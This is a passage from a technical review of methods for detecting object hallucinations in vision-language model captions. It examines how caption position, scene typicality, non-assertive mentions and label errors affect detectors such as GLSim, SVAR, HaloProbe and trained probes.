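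Entropy now beats every untrained internal signal on three of the four newer models. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' comparison, which didn't control for position, its average was lower than all of theirs. However, Hsu and colleagues used each method's published settings, adjusting only for the number of layers. GLSim had an AUROC of 52 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B even before matching, whereas Park and Li measured 76.1 for GLSim on the same model, so better settings would probably help it.

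The trained probes do much better. The hidden-state probe still scores 76 to 89 on matched mentions, so position can explain only part of its success.

### A probe that never had the image

The last row of the table shows that much of this success doesn't require the image either. For the text-only probe, Hsu and colleagues ran each caption through the VLM's own language model without the photo. They trained a logistic regression on the hidden states around the object word, as they did for the ordinary hidden-state probe, so the main difference between the two probes is whether the photo was present.

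On the four newer models, the photo adds only 3 to 6 points on matched mentions. For LLaVA-OneVision-2, the text-only probe scores 86, compared with 89 for the probe that had the photo. The photo adds more on LLaVA-1.5, where the two probes score 65 and 76.

The detector trained on attention to the image detects hallucinations about as well as the text-only probe, which has only the caption. It is a small neural network that uses the attention from the object word to every part of the image, in every layer and head. On LLaVA-1.5, it and the probe both score 65 on matched mentions. On the newer models it is at most 3 points ahead, and on LLaVA-OneVision-2 it is 4 points behind.

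A text-only probe could be using the way a model describes absent objects, which Hsu and colleagues think is recognisable in newer models. It may also be using the object word itself. Captioning models hallucinate some objects, such as dining tables, more often than others, and a probe could learn these rates from the hidden state at the word. Matching the positions doesn't remove this clue.

The image may still have contributed indirectly, because the VLM had the photo when it wrote the caption. If a blurry patch led to vague wording, the text-only probe could detect the problem from the wording. But it can't compare the word with the image, so its success is not evidence of text-image agreement. For a probe that has the photo, only its improvement over the text-only probe could be such evidence.

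### HaloProbe: position as a prior

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues designed the detector in *HaloProbe* to use an object's position in the caption without letting it crowd out the internal signals. They first showed that position can mislead a comparison of attention between real and hallucinated objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 falls as the caption goes on. Hallucinated objects attend to the image at least as much as real ones at most positions, but real objects have higher average attention overall because more of them come early.

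This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Here are some invented numbers:

| Objects | Attention early | Attention late | Share that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.18 |
| Hallucinated | 0.21 | 0.11 | 20% | 0.13 |

Hallucinated objects have slightly more image attention than real ones both early and late in the caption, but their overall average is much lower. Repetition also affects the comparison, because captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, and the first mention of an object attends more to the image than later mentions do. Comparing only first mentions at the same position largely removed the difference between real and hallucinated objects.

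HaloProbe uses two networks to separate these effects. The smaller one estimates $g$, the probability that an object is real given only its position and how often the caption mentions it. The other estimates $f$ from attention, output confidence and the same caption features. HaloProbe balances the second network's training data so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and level of repetition. The caption features therefore can't predict the label by themselves, and the network has to use the internal signals.

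With balanced data, $f/(1-f)$ estimates how much more likely the internal signals are for a real object than for a hallucinated one at the same position. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds $g/(1-g)$, which gives

$$p(\text{real})=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+(1-f)(1-g)}.$$

Suppose the internal signals count against an object, with $f=0.3$. Early in the caption, where $g$ might be 0.9, the result is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, so the object is probably real. Later, where $g$ might be 0.5, the result is 0.3, so the same internal evidence leads to the opposite conclusion, that the object is probably hallucinated.

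On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full detector had an AUROC of 93.5. Removing attention and output confidence lowered this to 81.7, while removing the caption features lowered it to 92.1. The internal signals, particularly attention, therefore contain most of the useful information. HaloProbe uses each head's attention separately, which seems to preserve information that SVAR loses by averaging, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues also found.

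The internal signals can themselves reveal position, though, so the shortcut could still account for part of the 92.1. On test data balanced by position, the network that estimates $f$ had an AUROC of 87.7 when trained on balanced data and 87.6 when trained on ordinary data. These scores are lower than on ordinary test data, but much too high for position to be the whole explanation. Balanced training raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, so it seems to have helped the network choose a cut-off rather than rank the objects.

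A harder test reversed the usual order by taking hallucinated objects from tokens 10 to 30 and real ones from tokens 110 to 130. HaloProbe was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a conventionally trained detector and 50% for guessing. The test is hard partly because $g$ makes early objects more likely to be classed as real, and here they are all hallucinated. A prompt that asks for small objects first could cause the same problem. One could retrain $g$ for such a prompt and keep the other network, but that would require new labelled captions.

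Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues don't compare HaloProbe with a probe that uses only the caption. On LLaVA-1.5, the model they studied most, a caption-only probe scored 65 in Hsu and colleagues' position-matched test, so HaloProbe's 87.7 probably reflects more than the caption's wording. On the newer models, where text-only probes reach 77 to 86, a score near 87.7 would be much weaker evidence that a detector uses the image.

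## Does high agreement mean the object is there, or that it usually would be?

A detector can depend on the image without checking for the object. The balloons and candles in a party photo make a table likely, whether or not one is visible. High agreement between the word "table" and the photo could therefore mean that the photo shows a table, or only that it shows the kind of scene that usually has one.

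Replacing the photo with a blank image can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes both the object and the scene. A better test would change only the object or only the scene.

### Four objects at a party

Suppose the party photo shows a cake and, for some reason, a surfboard leaning against the wall. It has no table and no zebra. Here are invented scores from two simple detectors, one that responds only to what is in the photo and one that responds only to what is typical of parties:

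| Object | In the photo? | Typical of parties? | Presence detector | Typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Surfboard | yes | no | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dining table | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Zebra | no | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose a photo of a party shows a cake and a surfboard, but no table or zebra. One detector measures whether an object is in the photo, and another measures whether it usually appears in such scenes. Both give the cake a high score and the zebra a low one. Their scores differ only for the surfboard, which is present but unexpected, and the table, which is expected but absent. COCO has few photos with surfboards at parties, so it provides few cases like the surfboard for telling the two detectors apart.

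An ordinary test can therefore give both detectors the same result. Suppose a model's captions mention 800 real objects, 90% of them typical of their scene, and 200 hallucinated ones, half of them typical. Given a random real object and a random hallucinated one, the typicality detector ranks them correctly if the real object is typical and the hallucinated one isn't, which happens 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. Another 50% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.70. An imperfect presence detector could easily have the same AUROC, for example if it gives high scores to 80% of the real objects and 40% of the hallucinated ones.

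If we keep only the atypical real objects and the typical hallucinated ones, the presence detector still scores 0.70, but the typicality detector scores 0.

This example assumes that hallucinated objects are less typical than real ones on average. This is compatible with the usual view that models hallucinate plausible things. An invented table fits a party much better than a zebra would, but perhaps not as well as the real cake.

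### Putting a number on "typical"

*CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for methods that reduce hallucination, calculates typicality from COCO's own labels. If $N(a)$ photos contain object $a$ and $N(a,o)$ contain both $a$ and $o$, then

$$C(a,o)=\frac{N(a,o)}{N(a)}.$$

One of its photos shows a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife. The overall score for this scene is 0.66 for a person, 0.26 for a dining table and 0.0006 for a zebra.

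People get a high score almost everywhere because so many photos contain them. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, correct for this with pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(a,o)=\log\frac{P(a,o)}{P(a)\,P(o)}.$$

If half of all photos contain a person, and half of photos with a knife also contain a person, the PMI between knife and person is 0, because the knife doesn't change the chance of a person being there.

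Zhou and colleagues used a related co-occurrence score to compare captions with and without hallucinations, and found higher scores for captions with hallucinations. But their formula adds up the co-occurrence of each *hallucinated* object with the other objects in the caption. Taken literally, it gives every caption without hallucinations a score of 0, so some of the difference may come from how the score is defined.

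### Typicality in the vision encoder

CLIP learns to pick out a photo's own caption from the captions in a training batch. For a photo $I$ with caption $T^+$, half of the training loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(I\cdot T^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{T}\exp(I\cdot T/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. Suppose $I\cdot T/\tau$ is 8 for a party photo and its own caption, and 2 for three other captions, about a bus, a zebra and a ski slope. The loss is then only 0.007. Recognising a party is enough, and there is almost nothing to gain from learning whether the party has a table.

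If the batch also contained the same caption with a nonexistent table added, and that version scored 8.5, the loss would be 0.98, and CLIP would have to learn the difference between the two captions to reduce it. An ordinary batch rarely contains a wrong caption so close to the right one.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, tested CLIP on near misses of this kind. They gave it 1,500 photos, each with one correct caption and 27 incorrect ones. For each photo, 21 of the incorrect captions added one to three objects that weren't there, and the other 6 removed or changed something. The added objects were random, common in the dataset, or often found with the objects in the photo.

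A widely used version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, gave the correct caption the highest score for only 19.0% of the photos, compared with 3.6% for guessing. The higher-resolution version in LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3%. Newer encoders did better, but even the best SigLIP model reached only 39.6%.

These figures understate CLIP's accuracy on individual comparisons, because the correct caption has to beat all 27 others. If the comparisons were independent, CLIP could get 94% of them right and still put the correct caption first only 19% of the time. They aren't independent, so its accuracy on individual comparisons is probably below 94%. The main results show that CLIP often scores a caption with an error above the correct one. They don't show whether this happens more often with typical absent objects than with random ones, so they don't establish that co-occurrence is the reason.

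To find out how much this matters for a VLM, Liu, Ji and colleagues trained CLIP on similar near misses and used the resulting encoder to retrain LLaVA-1.5. The new encoder ranked the correct caption first 88.8% of the time. In one version of the experiment, LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects rose from 85.7% to 88.3% on COCO and from 76.7% to 82.6% on NoCaps, a dataset with objects that COCO lacks. But the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucination fell only slightly, from 58.2% to 56.8%.

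So most caption hallucinations on LLaVA probably have another cause, or at least persist after this repair. One reason may be that CLIP's matching score uses a single vector for the whole photo, whereas LLaVA receives one for each patch. The patch vectors may preserve details that the single vector loses.

### Typicality in the patches and the word

Attention in the vision encoder mixes information from the rest of the photo into every patch, and the language model's layers mix it further. So a patch of floor under the cake could come to resemble "table" partly because of the balloons elsewhere in the picture.

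This mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have directly measured how much it raises the scores of absent objects. The indirect evidence points both ways. Neo and colleagues could usually remove an object from LLaVA's description by replacing only the visual tokens at and around the object, so mixing doesn't spread the object's identity evenly over the image. But Saini and colleagues reduced hallucinations of cups and bottles near tables by removing general caption statistics from the visual tokens.

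The hidden state of a written word also reflects the caption before it, so the word "table" and the image patches could be similar because both represent a party.

Suppose hidden states have one component for "party" and one for "table". An image patch that shows the party but no table has the state (3, 0). If the word "table" had the state (0, 2), its cosine similarity with that patch would be 0. In a caption about a party, the word's state might be (3, 2), and the similarity would be 0.83. A patch with a table, at (3, 2), would score higher, but 0.83 already makes the absent table look well supported.

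Zhou and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how one object in a caption can lead to another. The second object's score is its own evidence plus the first object's score, so strong evidence for a cake also counts as evidence for a table. They proved that the model makes fewer mistakes about the second object if the two occur together less often in the training data. The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, so it shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it matters in a real VLM.

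### What does GLSim's scene score measure?

GLSim adds a score for the whole scene to a score for the patches most relevant to the word. Park and Li also tested each part alone on COCO captions, with these AUROCs:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra |
|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| Patches only | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 83.0 |

The scene score works slightly better than the patch score, even though it doesn't depend on finding the object in any particular place. One would expect this if much of GLSim's success came from recognising which words fit the scene.

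Besides typicality, the scene score could work because the instruction token that stands for the scene contains a rough list of the objects in the photo. Lai and colleagues detected hallucinated objects by applying the logit lens to instruction tokens, which fits this idea, although typicality could explain part of that result too. Word position in the caption may also account for some of the scene score's success, since GLSim as a whole depends on position.

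Combining the patch and scene scores adds at least 4 points on both models, so the two scores' errors must be partly different. Only the patch score detected the invented dining table in the party image. Only the scene score detected the invented handbag in the motorcycle image, because handbags don't usually appear with motorcycles.

The handbag case is a good argument for using both scores, but it depends on typicality being useful evidence. The same reasoning would count against a real handbag hanging from the motorcycle. With GLSim's weights for LLaVA, 0.6 for the scene and 0.4 for the patches, the party example could come out like this:

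| Object | In the photo? | Scene score | Patch score | GLSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfboard | yes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Dining table | no | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

The patch score ranks these invented cases correctly, but the combined score reverses their order. If such cases are rare, GLSim can do worse on them and still improve its average, which is all a COCO test measures.

### Swapping and removing objects

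Several teams have separated an object's presence from its typicality by editing photos or choosing questions carefully. They tested VLMs' answers and captions rather than hallucination detectors, but the results show how strongly typicality affects the models.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, replaced an object in COCO photos with something unlikely. In one example, a bear takes the place of a person on skis. They made 1,387 edited images from 757 photos and asked nine models three types of question: about the new object, about an ordinary object that was in the photo before and after the edit (such as the skis), and about absent objects that often go with the one they had removed. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

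| Model | Missed ordinary object, original photo | Missed unlikely object, edited photo | Accuracy lost on ordinary object after edit | Accuracy gained on absent objects after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 12.4 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 17.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 18.2 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
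| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1 | 21.4 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0 | 27.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1 | 29.3 | 2.8 | 7.1 |

Xu and colleagues treat a high miss rate for the unlikely object as a sign that co-occurrence is misleading the model. But six of the nine models missed the unlikely object less often than the ordinary one in the original photo. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the unlikely objects, but it also missed 30.0% of the ordinary ones, so it may simply tend to answer "no". The unlikely objects may also be larger or more prominent than the ordinary ones.

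The last two columns are better evidence because they compare answers to the same questions before and after the edit. All nine models were worse at recognising the ordinary object after its usual companion was removed, and better at rejecting absent objects associated with that companion. But most of these changes are small, and the image editor may have damaged some of the ordinary objects. Typicality clearly affects the answers but usually doesn't determine them.

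The effect is much larger for absent objects that fit the scene especially well. Khayatan and colleagues built a benchmark called HalluScope, with 3,000 COCO photos in each of its two parts. For each photo they picked an object that was present, a random absent one, and the absent one with the highest total PMI with the objects in the photo. For a baseball game, these were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. They also asked a question that took the absent object for granted, such as which logo was on the batter's cap. These are the percentages of correct answers in the part based on COCO's own labels:

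| Model | Present | Random absent | Typical absent | Typical absent, taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 wrongly accepted 9% of the random objects and 45% of the typical ones as present. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' visual perception is adequate and that learned co-occurrence causes most of these mistakes.

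That conclusion goes a little too far, because objects that fit a scene are also more likely to resemble something in it. In the baseball photo, for example, an object detector initially reported a baseball cap, and a second check overruled it. Presumably something in the photo looks like a cap, and nothing looks like a statue. Part of the gap between typical and random objects may therefore come from visual mistakes. This doesn't affect the last column, where only the wording of the question changes.

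Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, masked objects in COCO photos until an object detector could no longer find them, but kept the rest of the scene. They then had several VLMs describe the results and chose about 800 images where all the models tended to mention the missing object. In 52.2% of cases, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that the object was visible when asked directly, and it mentioned the object in 68.6% of its descriptions. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 69.5% and 67.9%.

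These rates are far higher than they would be for random photos, because the team selected images that fooled the models. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the rates. The models often reported sinks in bathrooms, boats by the water and trains on railway tracks. A mask over the tracks might itself suggest that something is hidden, but the models evidently inferred a train from the rest of the scene.

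Pictures can also break several expectations at once. The ContraSense benchmark, from *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026), contains generated images such as a wooden boat in a bathroom or a black banana, with six multiple-choice questions about each. An image counts as correct only if all six answers are right. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% on these images and 86.1% on ordinary generated ones, while people scored 96.0% on the strange images. If the answers were independent, a score of 60% would mean getting about 92% of individual questions right.

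Most models did best on objects in the wrong setting, the category closest to the surfboard at the party. GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on these but 45.5% on objects in an impossible state or with the wrong function, such as a burning ice cube. An odd setting may even help models by making an object stand out.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the pictures with noise, and the models still averaged about 95% correct on the common-sense questions about ordinary images. High accuracy on typical content can therefore show very little about whether a model used the picture.

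All of the models in these experiments are at least a year old, and the strongest current ones may do better.

### The missing test of detectors

No published study seems to have tested internal hallucination detectors on such edited images, so nobody knows how much of their performance depends on whether the object is there and how much on whether it usually would be.

A few studies come close to separating an object's presence from its typicality. *HaloProbe* mentions earlier results for Internal Confidence and other detectors on 200 COCO photos chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations, but those photos don't separate the two. Kim and colleagues used pairs of photos that differ in one element, but didn't sort the pairs by how typical that element was. *CFCamo* (2026), a study of camouflaged objects, describes a method called CIPHER that uses edited images to find directions in the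 hidden states associated with hallucination. CIPHER removes those directions to reduce hallucination, so it doesn't test a detector.

A fairly simple test would be to remove the table from a party photo, leave the caption that mentions it unchanged, and recompute the detector's score for "table". The word's position and the earlier text stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the image. If the patch score fell sharply and the scene score hardly moved, that would be good evidence that the scene score measures typicality. Adding a surfboard to the same photo would test the opposite case, an object that is present but unusual for the scene. The test would also need an edit to an unrelated part of the photo, to measure how much editing alone changes the scores.

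A simpler version needs no editing. Researchers could calculate the co-occurrence of every object mentioned in ordinary COCO captions, then report AUROC for distinguishing real from hallucinated objects that are equally typical. This would resemble how Hsu and colleagues controlled for position, although typical objects could still have more lookalikes.

### Planted correlations in text-only models

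A direct test of how strong correlations affect detectors exists only for text. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise it was random. The team trained small language models on some of the people and kept others for testing.

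Some detectors worked well at $\rho=0$, but detection became much worse as $\rho$ rose to 0.9. This was true of confidence measures such as perplexity and entropy, and also of an attention score and a linear probe on the hidden states. The same thing happened when the team taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

They found a similar pattern with real facts. They took questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the people and things in each question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. On the 20% of questions with the most overlap, most detectors for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were barely better than guessing. This evidence is weaker because those questions may also differ from the rest in other ways.

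Their theory explains why confidence fails to separate facts from guesses. Suppose that 99% of people with a certain kind of surname have the answer +1 and 1% have −1. The best prediction for a new person with such a surname is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which looks very confident although the model's training data included nothing about that person. For people whose surnames carry no information, the best prediction is 0. Wang, Dong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that memorises its training examples and also generalises well will approach these values. Any cut-off below 0.98 will then accept guesses about new people in the first group as facts.

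Most of those guesses would be correct, like a VLM's mention of a table that is in the photo but that the model would have mentioned anyway.

For VLMs, the result applies most directly to output probabilities. If parties nearly always have tables in the training data, the model will give "table" a high probability for any image of a party. The result may also apply to probes on the word's hidden state, which can contain the same association.

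This result applies less clearly to signals computed from image patches. The language models had only the new people's names, while a VLM has a photo that may show the floor where the table should be. That evidence could lower Internal Confidence and GLSim's patch score for the word, provided that the patches don't already reflect what is typical. The planted correlations were also stronger than many in photographs. In the *CONCOR* example, the score for a dining table was only 0.26, compared with a $\rho$ of 0.9 in the hardest experiments.

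### When the model misreads the picture

Internal signals compare a word with the model's representation of the photo, not with the photo itself, so even a perfect measure of presence in that representation would miss the vision encoder's errors. If the encoder represents a leather seat as a handbag, the word "handbag" agrees with the image tokens even though the photo contains no handbag.

In the extreme case, the encoder produces exactly the same visual tokens for a photo of a seat and a photo of a handbag. With the same instruction and caption, every later hidden state and attention weight will then be the same too, as will any score or probe output based on them. No internal detector could accept "handbag" for the photo of the handbag and reject it for the photo of the seat. Real encoders rarely lose a distinction completely, but the less of it they preserve, the less information a detector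 has for telling the two photos apart.

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggested that a corrupted image representation would mislead even a detector that uses the image properly. The internal signals have no overall advantage on image-sensitive hallucinations, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because some of those errors may come partly from language. *Same Attention, Different Truths* likewise identifies both misleading visual cues and language patterns as causes of errors in Internal Confidence.

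It is hard to say how common misreadings are. HalluScope's high scores for present and random absent objects suggest that misreadings are rare, but random absent objects seldom resemble anything in the photo. An experiment that covered parts of the image suggested that misreadings cause most of LLaVA's object hallucinations, though it probably overestimated their share. Veikherman and colleagues found that the patches often contain the right colour or material when the model gives the wrong one, so many attribute errors should be detectable from inside the model.

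For errors that start in the encoder, typicality can be the most useful evidence left, as it was for the handbag. But it fails if the wrong label also fits the scene. If the encoder mistakes a low cupboard at the party for a table, the patches and the scene will both support "dining table". A person or a model with a different encoder would need to check the photo to catch that error.

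## What goes wrong when such a detector is put to use?

Captions sometimes mention objects without claiming they are in the picture. A description of the party photo might include "There is no dining table in the room" or "The cake has a picture of a dog on it." Both sentences can be true when the photo shows no table and no real dog. A detector that scores single words may flag "table" and "dog" anyway, and CHAIR would normally count both as hallucinations.

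Hsu and colleagues built a benchmark called NAME-Bench to test how detectors handle such mentions. It contains 25,497 object mentions from five VLMs' captions of COCO photos. GPT-4o read the captions without the photos and judged whether each one asserted that the object was there. They then used COCO's outlines to check whether it was. Two people relabelled 250 of the mentions, and their judgements of how the caption used the word matched GPT-4o's about 91% of the time.

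The benchmark has four kinds of non-assertive mention: hedged ("possibly a remote control"), depictive ("a painting of a ship"), purpose ("a bench for people to sit on") and negated ("no cars are visible"). They make up 1.3% of the object mentions in LLaVA-1.5's captions, but 4.2–5.0% in the four newer models' captions.

Hsu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the real objects that captions asserted. At these thresholds, the detectors flagged between 14% and 80% of the non-assertive mentions. (This leaves out HALP, which gives every object in a caption the same score.) For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the percentages were:

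| Detector | Hedged | Depictive | Purpose | Negated | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe, middle layer | 63 | 66 | 38 | 28 | 60 |
| Text-only probe | 56 | 66 | 33 | 19 | 56 |
| SVAR | 67 | 18 | 74 | 99 | 53 |
| Internal Confidence | 23 | 33 | 29 | 78 | 30 |
| Entropy | 33 | 33 | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| PAS | 24 | 19 | 20 | 58 | 24 |
| GLSim | 16 | 28 | 24 | 31 | 21 |

GLSim's low rates are weak evidence that it works well. With its default settings, it performed close to chance on this model even for ordinary mentions, and a detector performing at chance would flag 10% of everything.

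### Absent is not the same as false

Even a perfect detector of an object's presence would make such mistakes. This is how it would treat four captions:

| Caption | Table in the photo? | Caption true? | Score for "table" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dining table" | yes | yes | high | accepts, correctly |
| "a dining table" | no | no | low | flags, correctly |
| "no dining table" | no | yes | low | flags, wrongly |
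| "no dining table" | yes | no | high | accepts, wrongly |

Such a detector gets every denial wrong, flagging the true ones and passing the false ones. SVAR comes close, flagging 97–100% of negated mentions in all five models. Non-assertive mentions tend to come late in captions, which also lowers SVAR, but position can't be the whole reason, because SVAR flags only 4–22% of depictive mentions. When a caption mentions a picture of a dog on a cake, the image contains something dog-like for the model to attend to.

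The trained probes have more trouble with hedged and depictive mentions. On the four newer models, the hidden-state probe flagged 73–83% of hedged mentions when the object was absent and 43–47% when it was present. On LLaVA-1.5, the two rates were almost equal, at 64% and 62%. The text-only probe showed a similar but mostly smaller difference on the newer models, so part of the signal is in how these models write about absent objects.

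Flagging "possibly a bird" when the photo has no bird may not be a mistake, since many readers would want the warning. Hsu and colleagues therefore also counted hedges as claims and retrained the probes. On the newer models, the probes still flagged 29–58% of the other non-assertive mentions.

The problem affects the labels as well as the detectors. CHAIR counts about half of non-assertive mentions, which name an object without claiming it is in the image, as hallucinations. These miscounted mentions make up 28–37% of the hallucinations CHAIR finds on the newer models, compared with about 2% on LLaVA-1.5. A detector tested against CHAIR can therefore get credit for flagging true statements. This could explain some of SVAR's good results on newer models.

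### Can retraining or a filter fix it?

On LLaVA-1.5, retraining the probes greatly reduces false flags on non-assertive mentions. Hsu and colleagues added such mentions to the training data, labeled as not hallucinated. With twenty examples, in proportion to how often they occur in LLaVA's captions, the hidden-state probe's false-flag rate on these mentions fell from 52% to 23%. With about 100 examples, the rate fell to 4–6% for all five probes.

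On the newer models, the natural share of non-assertive data still left 16–46% flagged. Lowering that to 5–10% took five to ten times as much non-assertive data as on LLaVA-1.5, and the probes then caught fewer real hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hidden-state probe caught 57% of them, down from 69%.

The captions seem to cause most of this difficulty. When the newer models processed LLaVA-1.5's captions instead of their own, retraining with a similar amount of data reduced false flags to 2–11%. The training data also has to include each kind of mention the model produces. Leaving hedges out of the training data raised false flags on hedges from 18–24% to 44–58% for the newer models, even with the same total number of examples.

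The alternative is to filter out non-assertive mentions before running the detector. Hsu and colleagues trained a filter for this on the caption's hidden states without the image. It caught 62–69% of non-assertive mentions and reduced the training-free detectors' false flags from 14–57% to 2–19%. But it also let through 2–4% of the hallucinations on the newer models and 0.2% on LLaVA-1.5. The filter seems worth using for most purposes, though it misses about half of the hedges on the newer models.

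### How many of the flags would be right?

False flags on ordinary objects are a bigger problem than any of this, because most of the objects that a good model mentions are real. The hidden-state probe has a slightly higher AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (90) than on LLaVA-1.5-7B (87). But 28.2% of the objects that LLaVA asserts are hallucinated, compared with 6.6% of Qwen's. With the threshold at 10% false alarms on real objects, the published rates give these counts:

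| Per 1,000 asserted mentions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 282 | 66 |
| Hallucinated and flagged | 138 | 46 |
| Real but flagged | 72 | 93 |
| Share of these flags that are right | 66% | 33% |
| Non-assertive mentions in the same captions | 13 | 53 |
| Non-assertive and flagged | 7 | 32 |
| Share of all flags that are right | 64% | 27% |

The last two rows are approximate because they assume that the four kinds of non-assertive mention are as common in ordinary captions as in the benchmark.

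Retraining the Qwen probe with non-assertive examples at their natural share raises the proportion of correct flags only from 27% to 29%. The retrained probe catches 65% of hallucinations and flags 23% of non-assertive mentions, which gives 43 correct flags, 93 false flags on real objects and 12 on non-assertive mentions. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer hallucinations. For half of the flags on asserted objects to be right without missing more hallucinations, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 5%.

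Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged word. Deleting it would remove two real objects from Qwen's captions for every hallucination, a poor trade-off for someone who relies on the description. Asking the model a yes-or-no question about each flagged object would be more sensible. The detector does make the remaining text more reliable. Among the asserted objects it doesn't flag, about 2.4% are hallucinated for Qwen and 18% for LLaVA.

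Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Only 68% of the objects that NAME-Bench labels as hallucinations in Qwen's captions also count as hallucinations under CHAIR, mainly because CHAIR also accepts objects that people named in their own captions of the photo. Some of the 66 objects labeled as hallucinations are therefore probably in the photos but weren't outlined by COCO's annotators.

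False alarms are also unevenly spread over the caption. When Hsu and colleagues looked at real objects mentioned as late as the non-assertive ones, the trained probes flagged 11–21% of them rather than 10%. Small objects often come late, so the detector would wrongly flag them more often than large ones.

The errors that remain in better models may also be harder to detect. Lai and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA whose additional training, called RLAIF-V, had cut the share of hallucinated objects to 6.7%. GLSim's AUROC was 72.4 on this version, compared with 83.2 on LLaVA-1.5, and the Instruction Lens Score's was 80.1, compared with 86.9. Lai and colleagues suggest that the extra training had removed many of the easy cases. AUROC showed no such drop on a different version, LLaVA-RLHF.

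### "Training-free" scores need labels too

Even GLSim and SVAR need labelled captions for choosing their settings. These are the ones that Chen, Yang and colleagues used on two datasets. On COCO, they tuned them on 500 labelled photos for every model here except LLaVA-1.5. The GLSim weight is the scene score's share:

| Model | GLSim weight, COCO | GLSim weight, Objects365 | GLSim patches, COCO | GLSim patches, Objects365 | SVAR layers, COCO | SVAR layers, Objects365 |
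|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32 | 32 | 5–18 | 5–10 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4 | 8 | 1–7 | 1–15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 2–21 | 10–35 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8 | 8 | 1–10 | 5–18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 16 | 8 | 1–20 | 1–20 |

On COCO, GLSim's weight ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. For Gemma 4, it is 0.7 on COCO and 0.1 on Objects365, so the score depends mostly on the scene for COCO and almost entirely on patches for Objects365. PAS uses the first layer for LLaVA, as its designers intended, but for Qwen3-VL it uses a middle layer on COCO and one near the end on Objects365. Some of this variation could be chance, if many settings work about equally well.

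Tuning a detector gets harder as hallucinations become rarer. Park and Li's LLaVA captions mentioned about four objects per photo, so 500 photos would give roughly 1,900 mentions and 410 hallucinations. At Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate, the same number of mentions would include only about 125 hallucinations. COCO's photos are already labeled, but someone would have to label other kinds of images.

Setting the threshold also requires labels. Hsu and colleagues' method uses only real objects to set it, choosing the score that 10% of them exceed. This controls the false-alarm rate on similar captions, but not the share of hallucinations that the detector catches.

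The code that finds the words to score can also make mistakes. Chen, Yang and colleagues had to stop theirs from matching "table" inside "tablecloth". When a tokeniser dropped the spaces, "a calm man" became "acalman", and the code found "man" in the wrong place. Compounds such as "hot dog" and "teddy bear" can also cause false matches. On the newer models, Hsu and colleagues' trained probes flagged 47–77% of such false matches.

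### Attributes, relations and counts

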